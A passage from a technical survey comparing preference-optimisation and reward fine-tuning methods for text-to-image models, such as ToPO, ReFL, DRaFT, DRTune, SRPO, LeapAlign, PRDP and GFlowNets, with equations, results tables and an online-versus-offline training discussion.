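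**Words and regions.** In September 2026, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced *ToPO*, or token-oriented preference optimisation, which assigns credit to both image locations and denoising timesteps without a separate judge. If an image of a robot is preferred because the "42" on its chest is legible, most of the image is irrelevant to that preference. ToPO uses the reference model's errors to look for the relevant part. It adds the same noise to both images at four noise levels and compares the errors at each location. Errors of 0.1 and 0.4 give a contrast of 0.3, whichever image was preferred. Locations and timesteps with high contrast get more weight in the Diffusion-DPO loss. ToPO then uses the model's cross-attention, which links prompt words to image regions, to give more weight to regions linked to words on which the two images differ.

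Xu and colleagues trained ToPO and Diffusion-DPO three times each with matching data, settings and starting points, for only 500 updates:

| Average of three runs | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 20.93 | 0.259 | 0.25 |
| SD 1.5, ToPO | 21.55 | 0.290 | 0.81 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 22.29 | 0.300 | 0.93 |
| SDXL, ToPO | 22.25 | 0.314 | 1.03 |

The large gap on Stable Diffusion 1.5 needs some care because both methods started from a model already trained on the winning images, and that model alone scores 21.18 on PickScore. Diffusion-DPO ended below this starting point, and ToPO gained 0.37 rather than 0.62. On SDXL, ToPO was slightly behind on PickScore and ahead on HPS v2 and ImageReward. In a blind study with 16 participants and 300 prompts, people preferred ToPO's SDXL images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63% of comparisons, in line with HPS v2 and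 ImageReward.

Where ToPO places its weights seems to matter. In single runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore was 21.54 with the full method, 21.38 with the same weights placed randomly and 21.24 with equal weights. Words for colours, shapes and textures received 26% to 40% more weight than other words when they were the point of the prompt, but words for numbers and positions received no extra weight. ToPO requires a model that predicts noise and has cross-attention, so it would need to be adapted for flow-matching models.

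### The loss doesn't fix where the images come from

Nothing in the DPO formula specifies who made the two images, or when. What a method demands of them depends on the other parts of its training:

| Method | Judgment it needs | Can it use finished images from elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, DMPO, ToPO | A winner and a loser | Yes |
| Diffusion-KTO | Like or dislike | Yes |
| Diffusion LAIR | A score for every image in a group | Yes |
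| D3PO, temporal DPO | A winner and a loser | Only with a record of every denoising step |
| SPO | A verdict at each step | No; the current model draws the candidates |

The approximation in Diffusion-DPO's third move adds fresh noise to a finished picture, so the method needs no information about how the picture was made. It therefore works equally well with web users' images, photographs or the generator's own output. It can also take new pairs during training, as online DPO does.

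Temporal DPO shows that little can be inferred about the rest of a training loop from its loss. Yang and colleagues use the current model to generate five images for each prompt in a batch, store the full trajectories, train on pairs from the store and add new trajectories at regular intervals. They call this an "online off-policy learning routine". The same loss would give an offline method if the store were filled once and never updated. Wu and colleagues classify Temporal DPO as offline.

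## Other update rules: reward gradients, reward weighting and self-play

A reward model such as PickScore is a differentiable network, so backpropagation can give the slope of its score for every pixel value: how much the score would rise if that value increased slightly. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 such slopes. ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp and DRTune use them in training, while policy-gradient methods do not. In their survey, Wu and colleagues list all four under reinforcement learning, next to DDPO, but these four update the model differently and have different requirements. Several other rules need neither slopes nor a policy gradient. They weight the ordinary denoising loss by the reward, predict differences in reward, or train the model against its own earlier output.

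### Following the slope of the reward

The update is the chain rule applied to the finished image:

$$\nabla_\theta r(x_0,c)=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}$$

The reward model supplies the first factor. The second requires backpropagation through the sampler, because every denoising step uses the weights. The rule does not compare groups of images or need random steps, so it works on flow-matching models without modification. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp, which reached an HPS v2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes on four A100 processors, while DDPO took about 23 hours.

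Reward-gradient methods need a reward with a usable gradient. Counts and other scores that change in jumps have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they can't guide training. Sometimes a smooth substitute is available. Prabhudesai and colleagues removed books from pictures with the reward $1-c$, where $c$ is a detector's confidence that it sees a book. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), who introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, rebuilt JPEG compression from differentiable operations to train for small files. Without a substitute, the method has to change. *Improving Compositional Text-to-image Generation with Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes its training as a form of ReFL, but its score comes from a vision-language model's answers and has no usable gradient. The method therefore multiplies the loss by the score, which makes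 it a form of reward weighting.

Backpropagation through a whole sampling run raises two problems. The first is memory, because it needs the intermediate values of every layer at every step. Prabhudesai and colleagues put this at about 20 gigabytes for one step of Stable Diffusion and about 1 terabyte for 50. Training small low-rank matrices added to each layer (LoRA) instead of the full weights halves that. Gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the values and recomputes the rest, brings it down to 15 gigabytes but roughly doubles the computation.

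The other problem is that the gradient is multiplied by a new factor at each step on the way back. If every step enlarged it by 20%, it would be about 9,100 times as large after 50 steps. Clark and colleagues measured gradient growth, and *You Only Look One Step* (2025) also reports it in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Clark and colleagues found that clipping the gradient only partly helped. The methods differ mostly in where they cut the chain.

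### Four ways to cut the chain

**ReFL** (reward feedback learning) came first. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, noticed that the final quality of a picture is visible before the end. At any step the model can guess the finished image directly:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

They scored these guesses along a 40-step run. In the first 15 steps every guess scored badly. After step 30 the scores separated good pictures from bad ones. One update therefore goes as follows:

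1. Pick one of the last ten steps at random.
2. Denoise up to that step without keeping anything for backpropagation.
3. Take that step with gradients on, guess the finished image and score it.
4. Backpropagate through this one step only, and add the ordinary denoising loss on a set of real images to limit overfitting.

**DRaFT** (direct reward fine-tuning) scores the real final image and maximises the expected reward. The full version backpropagates through all 50 steps, while DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last $K$. Clark and colleagues tried $K$ from 1 to 50 on HPS v2, and small values gave faster training and higher rewards. Their most efficient variant, DRaFT-LV, trains only the last step. It makes two slightly noised copies of the finished image, denoises them and adds up their gradients. DRaFT-LV takes about 10% more computation than DRaFT-1 and learns about twice as fast.

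The two papers disagree about training on the last denoising step alone. Xu, Liu and colleagues found this very unstable, with bad results, so ReFL picks its step at random. Clark and colleagues found it the best choice, although DRaFT-1 is the same algorithm as ReFL restricted to the last step. They trained only LoRA matrices, which may have kept the updates small enough to avoid the instability. Those matrices act at every step, so an update computed at the last step also affects the earlier ones.

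**AlignProp** backpropagates through a random number of denoising steps, between 0 and 50, for each update. When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through the full run instead, the model collapsed within two epochs and generated the same image for every prompt. After 100 epochs, using a random number of steps reached an HPS v2 reward of 3.30, compared with 3.14 for a fixed 10 steps and 2.91 for one.

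**DRTune** (deep reward tuning), from Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024) in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, keeps early steps in training but blocks the route along which gradients explode. Write one step of any sampler as

$$x_{t-1}=a_t x_t+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(\mathrm{sg}(x_t),t)+c_t\epsilon$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means that backpropagation treats its contents as a constant. The gradient can then travel back only through the plain multiplication by $a_t$, and step $t$ contributes

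$$\Big(\prod_{s<t}a_s\Big)\,b_t\,\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial\theta}$$

Each step's contribution to the gradient can be computed without backpropagating through the network at any other step, so training can use five evenly spaced steps out of 50 and skip the rest, which saves memory and time. The gradient omits the effect of an early change on the network's later predictions.

Wu, Hao and colleagues gave each method two hours on four A100 processors with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each column comes from models trained on that reward:

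| Method | Steps that receive gradients | HPS v2.1 | Aesthetic score | Asymmetry (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | One of the last 20 | 39.43 | 9.91 | 0.733 |
| DRaFT-LV | The last | 39.02 | 9.62 | 0.765 |
| DRaFT-10 | The last 10 | 37.62 | 8.32 | 0.725 |
| AlignProp | A random number, up to 50 | 34.04 | 6.63 | 0.784 |
| DRTune | 5, spread over the run | 40.63 | 10.36 | 0.055 |

AlignProp's last place seems inconsistent with the results in its own paper. Part of the explanation is that the paper compared methods after the same number of epochs, and an epoch takes much longer with AlignProp. But Clark and colleagues found that short chains did better even with equal numbers of updates, so the longer epochs can't explain the whole difference.

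The last column, symmetry, is the most informative because symmetry depends on the layout, which the early steps settle, and only DRTune learned it. Its lead on preference scores is small. The aesthetic predictor learned from ratings between 1 and 10, so an average score of 10.36 means that training has exploited a weakness in the predictor. Wu, Hao and colleagues noticed that very high aesthetic scores could come with worse pictures, and when they trained SDXL on HPS v2.1, they stopped training early. In a study with 400 prompts, people chose that model's images over the original's 69% of the time, with the lowest rate for photographs.

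All these methods usually fail through over-optimisation, because an accurate gradient leads the model directly to flaws the reward model misses. Clark and colleagues found that their models first improved, then collapsed into producing near-identical images. They tried a KL penalty and early stopping, but scaling the trained LoRA matrices by a factor below 1 worked best. This moves the model partway back to its original weights.

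### SRPO and LeapAlign

ReFL can't train early steps because its guess is poor when the image is mostly noise. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, found a way round this called Direct-Align. They take a finished image and add noise $\epsilon$ that they have drawn themselves. Since they know the noise, they could subtract it and recover the image exactly. They let the model predict only a small part of it:

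$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\Delta\sigma\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\sigma_t-\Delta\sigma)\,\epsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the weights of image and noise in the mixture. If the mixture is 95% noise, so $\sigma_t=0.95$ and $\alpha_t=0.05$, and the model's prediction for a pixel is off by 0.1, ReFL's estimate is off by $0.95\times0.1/0.05=1.9$, which makes it useless. With $\Delta\sigma=0.025$ the error is only 0.05, and the reward model receives a recognisable picture.

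SRPO (semantic relative preference optimisation) adds a new reward to this. It scores one image twice with the same reward model, once with words such as "Realistic photo" in front of the prompt and once with "CG Render", and rewards the difference. Whatever the reward model likes regardless of the words, such as HPS v2's taste for reddish tones, should largely cancel. In the full method the reward and the penalty act at different timesteps. Ten trained annotators and three experts judged the results on 500 prompts, with FLUX.1-dev as the starting model:

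| Training | Realism rated excellent | Overall rated excellent | HPS v2.1 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 5.3% | 0.289 | – |
| ReFL | 5.5% | 3.1% | 0.298 | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 8.3% | 4.7% | 0.296 | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 5.3% | 3.7% | 0.297 | 480 |
| Direct-Align with the ordinary reward | 5.9% | 3.9% | 0.294 | 16 |
| SRPO | 38.9% | 29.4% | 0.289 | 5.3 |

Direct-Align alone didn't make the pictures more realistic, so the improvement came mainly from the relative reward. HPS v2.1 scores didn't reflect it. The comparison is a little unfair to the other methods, because SRPO used control words for realism and the plain reward did not. However, adding realism words to the original model's prompts didn't close the gap. The control also works only for words that are well represented in the reward model's training data. "Cyberpunk", which is rare in that data, produced grid-like artefacts.

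LeapAlign, by Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), brings back the part of the gradient that DRTune throws away. It generates an image in the normal way, picks two times $k>j$ on the trajectory, and replaces the long route with two straight leaps:

$$\hat x_j=x_k-(k-j)\,v_\theta(x_k),\qquad \hat x_0=x_j-j\,v_\theta(x_j)$$

The leaps miss their targets slightly. LeapAlign adds the missing difference as a constant, so the reward model scores the real finished image while the gradient follows the leaps. Pairs of leaps that miss by a lot get less weight. Let $G_k$ and $G_j$ be the derivatives of the two predicted velocities with respect to the weights, and let $M$ be the derivative of the velocity at time $j$ with respect to the noisy image $x_j$. The gradient of the finished image then has three parts:

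$$-(k-j)\,G_k\;-\;j\,G_j\;+\;\alpha\,j(k-j)\,M\,G_k$$

The third part describes how a change at time $k$ alters the prediction at time $j$. It is also the part that can explode, so Liang and colleagues multiply it by $\alpha=0.3$. With $k=0.8$ and $j=0.3$, this reduces its coefficient from 0.15 to 0.045.

With HPS v2.1 as the reward, LeapAlign raised FLUX.1-dev's score on it from 0.308 to 0.409, while DRTune reached 0.388. The restored term explains little of this lead, because LeapAlign still reached 0.406 without it. Scoring the real image and weighting the leaps probably matter more. With the same reward and GenEval's training prompts, LeapAlign raised GenEval accuracy from 65.4% to 74.2%, compared with 71.0% for DRTune and 72.3% for MixGRPO. MixGRPO was better at counting, with 80% against 72.5%. Flow-GRPO got a smaller model to 95% by training on GenEval's own checks. LeapAlign can't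 do that because those checks aren't differentiable, and Liang and colleagues leave such rewards to future work.

### Weighting the denoising loss by the reward

The simplest way to use a score without a slope is to keep the pretraining loss and let good images count for more. Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*. They generated images for prompts that combined objects with colours, numbers and backgrounds, had people mark about 27,000 of them as good or bad, and trained a reward model $r_\phi$ to predict the mark as a number between 0 and 1. Then they minimised

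$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[-r_\phi(x_0,c)\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\big]$$

In practice, the denoising error replaces $-\log p_\theta$. The second term, computed on images from the pretraining data, keeps the model from losing its ability to generate other kinds of images.

Without that term, a fully flexible model would end at $p\propto p_{\text{ref}}\,r_\phi$. If two images are equally likely at the start and have rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, the tuned model draws the better one three times as often. Training still pushes the model towards the worse image, because its weight is small but positive. Xu, Liu and colleagues blame this for the method's poor results in their tests. On 466 prompts from real users, people preferred its images to those of the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in only 39.5% of comparisons, against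 58.8% for ReFL. ReFL is their own method, so they were testing a rival, and their prompts were much more varied than those Lee and colleagues had used.

Lee and colleagues generate their images once, before training. The method becomes online if each round repeats the procedure with new images from the tuned model. In the idealised case, $n$ rounds lead to $p\propto p_{\text{ref}}\,r_\phi^{\,n}$, so after three rounds the ratio of 3 to 1 becomes 27 to 1. RAFT, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, also works in rounds but keeps only the best-scoring images instead of weighting them all. Repeated sharpening can quickly make the model worse. In tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues, RAFT won 49.9% of comparisons with the untuned model after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three.

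A current form of reward weighting deals with both faults. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, let the weight $r$ go below zero and add an anchor:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[r\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(\epsilon-x_0)\|^2+\beta(r)\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{anc}}(x_t,t)\|^2\Big]$$

Here $x_0$ is a generated image, $x_t$ is the same image with fresh noise, and $v_{\text{anc}}$ is the velocity that a fixed model, such as the pretrained one, predicts. For a single value, the minimum lies at $(r\,v_{\text{tgt}}+\beta v_{\text{anc}})/(r+\beta)$, with $v_{\text{tgt}}=\epsilon-x_0$. Suppose the anchor predicts 0.60, the image's own velocity is 1.00 and $\beta=4$. A reward of 1 moves the prediction to 0.68, towards the image, and a reward of −1 moves it to 0.47, away from it. This works only while $r+\beta$ is positive. Otherwise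 the loss has no minimum, and the model could lower it forever by moving further away. (DiffusionNFT, a special case, lowers $\beta$ as $r$ rises so that their sum stays constant.)

This method, reward-based velocity matching (RVM), doesn't need a record of the sampling steps that produced an image, so it can use a fast deterministic sampler. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Choi and colleagues found that RVM gave better image quality than the trajectory-based methods they tested and used less compute for both generation and updates.

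### Predicting the difference between two rewards

PRDP (proximal reward difference prediction), which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from the same algebra as DPO, which turns the difference between two rewards into a difference between two log-ratios. DPO then asks only which image won. PRDP has a score for both, so it can ask by how much:

$$\Big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(a)-\ell_\theta(b)]-[r(a)-r(b)]\Big)^2,\qquad \ell_\theta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

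If $\beta=0.1$ and the images score 0.8 and 0.3, the log-ratios should differ by 5. A difference of either 3 or 7 gives a loss of 0.04, so overshooting is penalized as much as undershooting by the same amount. A model that predicts every difference exactly is also optimal under the original objective.

PRDP can use any reward because it doesn't differentiate the reward. But $\ell_\theta$ adds up the probabilities of all the steps the sampler took, so PRDP needs stored trajectories and a sampler with random steps. The sum can also change a lot in one update. Deng and colleagues therefore limit how far it can move from its value under the previous version of the model, much as PPO clips its ratio. With this limit, they trained on more than 100,000 prompts, a scale at which their reinforcement learning baselines failed.

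### Self-play against earlier versions

SPIN-Diffusion, from Yuan and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, uses neither a reward nor a human comparison for its losing images. It needs a curated set of good images with prompts. In round $k$, the current model $\theta_k$ draws an image for each prompt, and training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(B\,(s^{\text{curated}}-s^{\text{own}})\big)$$

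where $s$ is again the reduction in denoising error, now measured against $\theta_k$. This is the Diffusion-DPO loss with a curated image as the winner and the model's own picture as the loser. The trained model then becomes $\theta_{k+1}$, which draws the losers for the next round and serves as the new reference.

At the start of a round, both values of $s$ are zero, and the gradient depends on the difference between the average contributions of the curated images and the model's own images. If the two sets have the same distribution, these contributions are equal and training stops by itself. The curated set also limits how good the model can become, because the method has no information about anything better.

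Yuan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the winning images from Pick-a-Pic and reported that the model overtook Diffusion-DPO in the second round. The training still relied on human preferences, because people had chosen those winners. Simply imitating the winners helps Stable Diffusion 1.5 but harms SDXL, and self-play with them would probably harm SDXL too. Photographs or the output of a better model would be a more sensible curated set for a strong generator.

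### Sampling in proportion to the reward

A model trained to maximise a reward without a penalty does best by drawing only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are instead trained to draw each image with probability proportional to its reward, so an image that scores nearly as high as the best one is drawn nearly as often. If three images have rewards of 5, 4 and 1, the model should draw them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time.

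DAG (diffusion alignment with GFlowNet), which Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Improving GFlowNets for Text-to-Image Diffusion Alignment*, trains a second network $F$ along with the generator so that at every step

$$F(x_t)\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=F(x_{t-1})\,q(x_t\mid x_{t-1}),\qquad F(x_0)=R(x_0,c)$$

where $q$ is the fixed probability of adding noise and $R$ is a positive reward. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. Multiplying the equations for all the steps and adding up over every noisy path to an image leaves $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\propto R(x_0,c)$.

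GFlowNets improve diversity compared with DDPO or DRaFT, which have no penalty, but their advantage over methods with a penalty is less clear. The optimum of those methods, $p_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, also gives some probability to second-best images, and a GFlowNet with that expression as its $R$ would have the same target. Variety depends on how steeply $R$ rises. If it rises too gently, mediocre images dominate because there are so many of them. For example, one image with a reward of 10 among 1,000 with a reward of 0.1 would appear only 9% of the time. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (Liu et al., 2024) describes a later variant that matches the gradients of these quantities instead of their values. It learns faster but needs a differentiable reward.

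### What each update rule needs

The table also includes policy gradients and Diffusion-DPO for comparison. "Step probabilities" means the Gaussian probabilities of individual denoising steps, which exist only if the sampler adds noise.

| Update rule | Differentiable reward | Pairs | Stored trajectory | Likelihood estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient (DDPO, Flow-GRPO) | No | No | Yes | Step probabilities |
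| Diffusion-DPO | No reward | Winner and loser | No | Denoising error stands in |
| ReFL, DRaFT-LV | Yes | No | No | None |
| Full DRaFT, AlignProp, DRTune | Yes | No | Only during the update | None |
| LeapAlign | Yes | No | Two noisy images and the result | None |
| SRPO | Yes | No; two prompts for one image | No | None |
| Reward weighting (Lee and colleagues) | No | No | No | Denoising error stands in |
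| RVM | No | No | No | None |
| PRDP | No | Two scored images | Yes | Step probabilities |
| SPIN-Diffusion | No reward | Curated image and own image | No | Denoising error stands in |
| GFlowNet (DAG) | No | No | Yes | Step probabilities |

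## Online or offline: whether new images are made during training

An offline method can correct only the mistakes that appear in its stored images. Suppose a model draws three giraffes when the prompt asks for four, and training on stored pairs corrects the count. If the model then starts to fuse two of the necks, a fault that appears in none of the stored images, the loss does not penalise it. An online method generates new images from the updated model, so the judge can give the fused necks a low score and the next update can train the model to avoid them.

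Generating new images during training takes a lot of computing. Diffusion-DPO avoids this when it trains on stored pairs. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) train online in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, using batches of 2,048 pairs. Each pair is the best and worst of eight new images, so one update requires 16,384 images, at ten denoising steps each.

Online training also nearly always relies on automatic scoring, because people cannot judge new images quickly enough. In these experiments, five scoring networks rank the images, producing 81,920 scores per update. A person who spent ten seconds on each group of eight images would need almost six hours for the same update.

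Offline runs are also easier to repeat. Researchers can compare two losses on exactly the same images, and anyone can inspect the labels before training. In an online run, the images depend on the model's current weights, so a small change in the learning rate also changes the training data. If a commercial model judges the images and its owner later replaces it, nobody can repeat the run exactly.

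### Rival uses of the words

Wu and colleagues distinguish on-policy from off-policy only among online methods, while the survey of diffusion alignment by Liu and colleagues treats the on-policy/off-policy distinction as separate from the online/offline one. In the survey, "online" refers to when the feedback arrives, and "on-policy" refers to which model made the images. Under that usage, a method can be offline and, at least for its first update, on-policy. Tang and colleagues (2024), who study language models, argue that an offline algorithm is in effect online if its data are refreshed during training.

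Papers about single methods use these terms more loosely. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, call their method both offline and off-policy, although its images come from the model they are about to tune. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, call DPO off-policy and GRPO on-policy. Their DPO pairs also come from the starting model, so they are drawing the distinction that Wu and colleagues call offline versus online.

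Most methods can be classified by asking whether every image and judgment could have been prepared before the first training update. If so, the method is offline, whatever its loss. This includes methods that generate images during training with a model that never changes, as the Flow-GRPO paper does for its offline baselines.

### The same reward with a frozen or a refreshed generator

In an appendix to that paper, Liu and colleagues compare several update rules under one reward. At every step, each method receives a group of new images for a prompt, with the same group size as Flow-GRPO. The methods use the group differently:

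- Fine-tuning copies the image with the highest reward.
- Reward weighting copies all the images, with weights from a softmax over their rewards.
- DPO takes the highest-scoring image as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser.

Each of these has an offline and an online version. In the offline version, the pretrained model generates the images throughout training. In the online version, the model that generates them is updated every 40 steps. Both versions generate images during training, but the first counts as offline because its frozen model could have generated them all in advance. Generating them later gives no information about the new mistakes of the model being trained.

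Online DPO did better than offline DPO and came second to Flow-GRPO, which led by a wide margin. Fine-tuning also improved over time, but reward weighting did not. These results are for the PickScore reward, and Liu and colleagues report similar results for GenEval's checks.

Reward weighting probably fails because its weights are too even. If one image in a group of 24 has a PickScore of 22.7 and the others have 21.7, a plain softmax gives the best image only 11% of the weight. The model then trains mostly on its own ordinary output. Fine-tuning on the best image alone is much more selective.

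For DPO, this is good evidence that fresh images help, since the reward and the loss stayed the same. The size of the benefit is harder to judge because Liu and colleagues show only learning curves. They also searched for a good $\beta$ for online DPO and found that very small values could make training collapse. If offline DPO didn't get the same search, part of the gap may come from tuning. Fresh images don't explain Flow-GRPO's lead over online DPO, since both methods use them, but DPO learns from only two images in each group while Flow-GRPO learns from all of them.

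### When the judge changes along with the images

Hu and colleagues report a similar comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows the percentage of Pick-a-Pic test prompts for which each trained model's image outscored the original model's. Diff.-NPO is their own method.

| Training | PickScore | HPS v2 | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, offline | 73.4 | 80.7 | 56.3 | 74.9 | 71.7 |
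| Fine-tuning, online | 40.4 | 46.6 | 55.0 | 53.2 | 59.3 |
| DPO, offline | 73.3 | 69.8 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 63.4 |
| DPO, online | 77.4 | 82.5 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 73.4 |
| Diff.-NPO, online | 81.6 | 84.6 | 60.3 | 85.1 | 80.8 |

Online DPO beats offline DPO in every column of the table, but this doesn't show that fresh images are the reason, because the reward source changed along with the sampling. Offline DPO learned from the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users, while online DPO learned from pairs picked by average rank across five scorers, the same five that form the table's columns.

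The gaps suggest that online DPO's lead depends a good deal on the scorer used. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic users' choices, so it should be the scorer closest to the offline labels. Online DPO leads by only 4.1 points on PickScore, compared with 19.3 on ImageReward, which was trained on other people's rankings. The online pairs also have a stronger contrast because each pairs the best and worst of eight images.

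For fine-tuning, the order reverses, and the offline version scores better in every column. Hu and colleagues attribute this to image quality, since the online images had only ten denoising steps and the stored winners were generally better. That is plausible, though they didn't test it by repeating the online run with more steps. Fine-tuning copies whatever flaws the short sampling leaves. DPO is less affected by them because the winner and the loser both had ten steps and share many of these flaws.

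Hu and colleagues also write that offline fine-tuning trails the preference methods. Their table shows this for online DPO and Diff.-NPO, but offline fine-tuning beats offline DPO on four of the five scorers. This advantage over offline DPO agrees with Fu and colleagues' results for the same generator.

### Diff.-NPO: a second point of comparison

Diff.-NPO (diffusion Nash preference optimisation) starts from a game between two copies of the generator. Each copy is rewarded when a judge prefers its images to the other's and penalised for moving away from the reference model. At the Nash equilibrium, neither copy can gain by changing its strategy. An image's value is the probability that the judge prefers it to the model's own images. The game therefore needs no fixed score for each image and allows for cyclic preferences, which the Bradley–Terry model can't represent.

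In practice the method is online DPO with one change. DPO measures progress against the frozen reference model, while Diff.-NPO measures it partly against the previous version of the model as well:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(B\big[\gamma\,(s^w_{\text{ref}}-s^l_{\text{ref}})+(1-\gamma)\,(s^w_{\text{prev}}-s^l_{\text{prev}})\big]\Big)$$

Here $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the reduction in denoising error since the reference model, and $s_{\text{prev}}$ is the reduction since the previous version. With $\gamma=1$ the loss is the ordinary DPO loss, and with $\gamma=0$ it compares the model only with its previous version.

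Suppose the winner's error was 0.104 under the reference model, 0.101 under the previous version and 0.100 now, while the loser's error has stayed the same. With $B=1000$, DPO gives a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.018, so further improvement would reduce the loss very little. At $\gamma=1/2$, the margin is 2.5 and the loss is 0.079, so further improvement would reduce the loss more.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a middle value of $\gamma$ worked best. PickScore was 21.26 at $\gamma=1$, 21.48 at $\gamma=1/2$ and 21.29 at $\gamma=1/9$, and ImageReward was 0.69, 0.89 and 0.81, respectively. Online DPO and Diff.-NPO used the same kind of fresh pairs, so comparing them is fairer than comparing online and offline DPO.

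The gain is not evidence about cyclic preferences, however, because the average rank puts the eight images for a prompt in a single order, which rules out cycles within a group. The gain supports the second point of comparison, but the game-theoretic argument for it remains untested here.

### DPO against GRPO on generators that use tokens

Tong and colleagues found a less clear advantage for online training, but they tested Janus-Pro, which is an autoregressive model, not a diffusion model. It generates an image one visual token at a time, as a language model generates text, without denoising. This makes the probability of a finished image easy to compute, so DPO doesn't need the approximations that Diffusion-DPO makes.

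Both methods trained on the same set of about 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench. For DPO, the starting model generated four images per prompt before training, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. For GRPO, the current model generated groups of four images during training, and the same reward model scored them. With the HPS reward, computing time was nearly equal, at 2.99 hours for DPO and 2.92 for GRPO. GenEval, which uses short template prompts, was used to test the models on unfamiliar prompts.

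| Reward | T2I-CompBench: DPO | T2I-CompBench: GRPO | GenEval: DPO | GenEval: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
| HPS | 53.90 | 50.49 | 77.31 | 79.18 |
| ImageReward | 55.67 | 49.76 | 77.67 | 79.26 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.91 | 48.01 | 80.03 | 80.99 |
| T2I-CompBench's own checks | 57.81 | 50.01 | 78.86 | 79.44 |

With every reward, DPO scored higher on prompts like those used in training, while GRPO scored higher on GenEval. The GenEval differences are small, between 0.6 and 1.9 points, but DPO with HPS or ImageReward scored below the untrained model there. The two methods differ in both loss and sampling, so the table doesn't show which difference made GRPO generalise better.

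In a second experiment, Tong and colleagues isolated the effect of sampling more closely by letting the DPO model draw and rank new pairs after each training cycle, with the latest model as the new reference. With the HPS reward, the T2I-CompBench score rose from 53.90 to 55.07 after the first refresh, then only to 55.19 and 55.28. GenEval rose from 77.31 to 77.63 and 78.16, then fell to 77.45. Tripling the number of prompts instead, with all the images from the starting model, took about as long as three rounds of training and gave 54.30 on T2I-CompBench and 79.25 on GenEval. New images for the old prompts therefore helped more on T2I-CompBench, where the material was more familiar, while new prompts helped more on GenEval.

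This looks like the opposite of the Flow-GRPO result, where GRPO beat DPO on the task it trained for. The model type may be the reason, since DPO is exact on Janus-Pro. The runs were also short and the groups were small. After a few hours of training, the model may not have changed much, so the stored images would still resemble the ones it generates.

Discrete flow models are a third type. Like Janus-Pro they represent a picture as tokens, but they begin with random tokens and revise many positions at each step. Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *dFlowGRPO*, adapt Flow-GRPO to them. There is no Gaussian noise to give a step its probability, so the method works it out from the sampler's own rule:

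1. For each position, the model predicts what the final token will be.
2. Given a final token, the sampler's transition rates fix the chance that the position stays as it is or jumps to some other token.
3. Averaging this chance over several predicted final tokens gives the probability of the change that actually happened.
4. The product over all positions is the probability of the whole step.

An image has 576 positions, which makes the importance ratio very unstable. If every token becomes 1% more likely, the ratio for the step is about 308. dFlowGRPO therefore uses the geometric mean over positions, which here is 1.01. Averaging over more predicted tokens in the third step also helped. PickScore reached 22.50 after 2,300 updates with 24 predicted tokens per position, but took 4,100 updates to reach 22.47 with one.

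On FUDOKI, a discrete flow model, training raised PickScore from 20.87 to 23.00 and GenEval accuracy from 61% to 93%. The starting figures were measured without classifier-free guidance. With it, the original model already scored 77% on GenEval, so the practical gain is smaller. Wan and colleagues also report that dFlowGRPO outperforms online DPO on FUDOKI. Both methods generate new images during training, so this result is consistent with Flow-GRPO's findings on update rules but doesn't show whether to train online.

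### The case for stored images: PNAPO

Online training does well in several of these comparisons, but ordinary Diffusion-DPO is a weak representative of offline training. When it trains on a stored image that a flow-matching model generated, it mixes in fresh random noise. This discards useful information, because the model made that image by following a nearly straight path from one particular noise sample.

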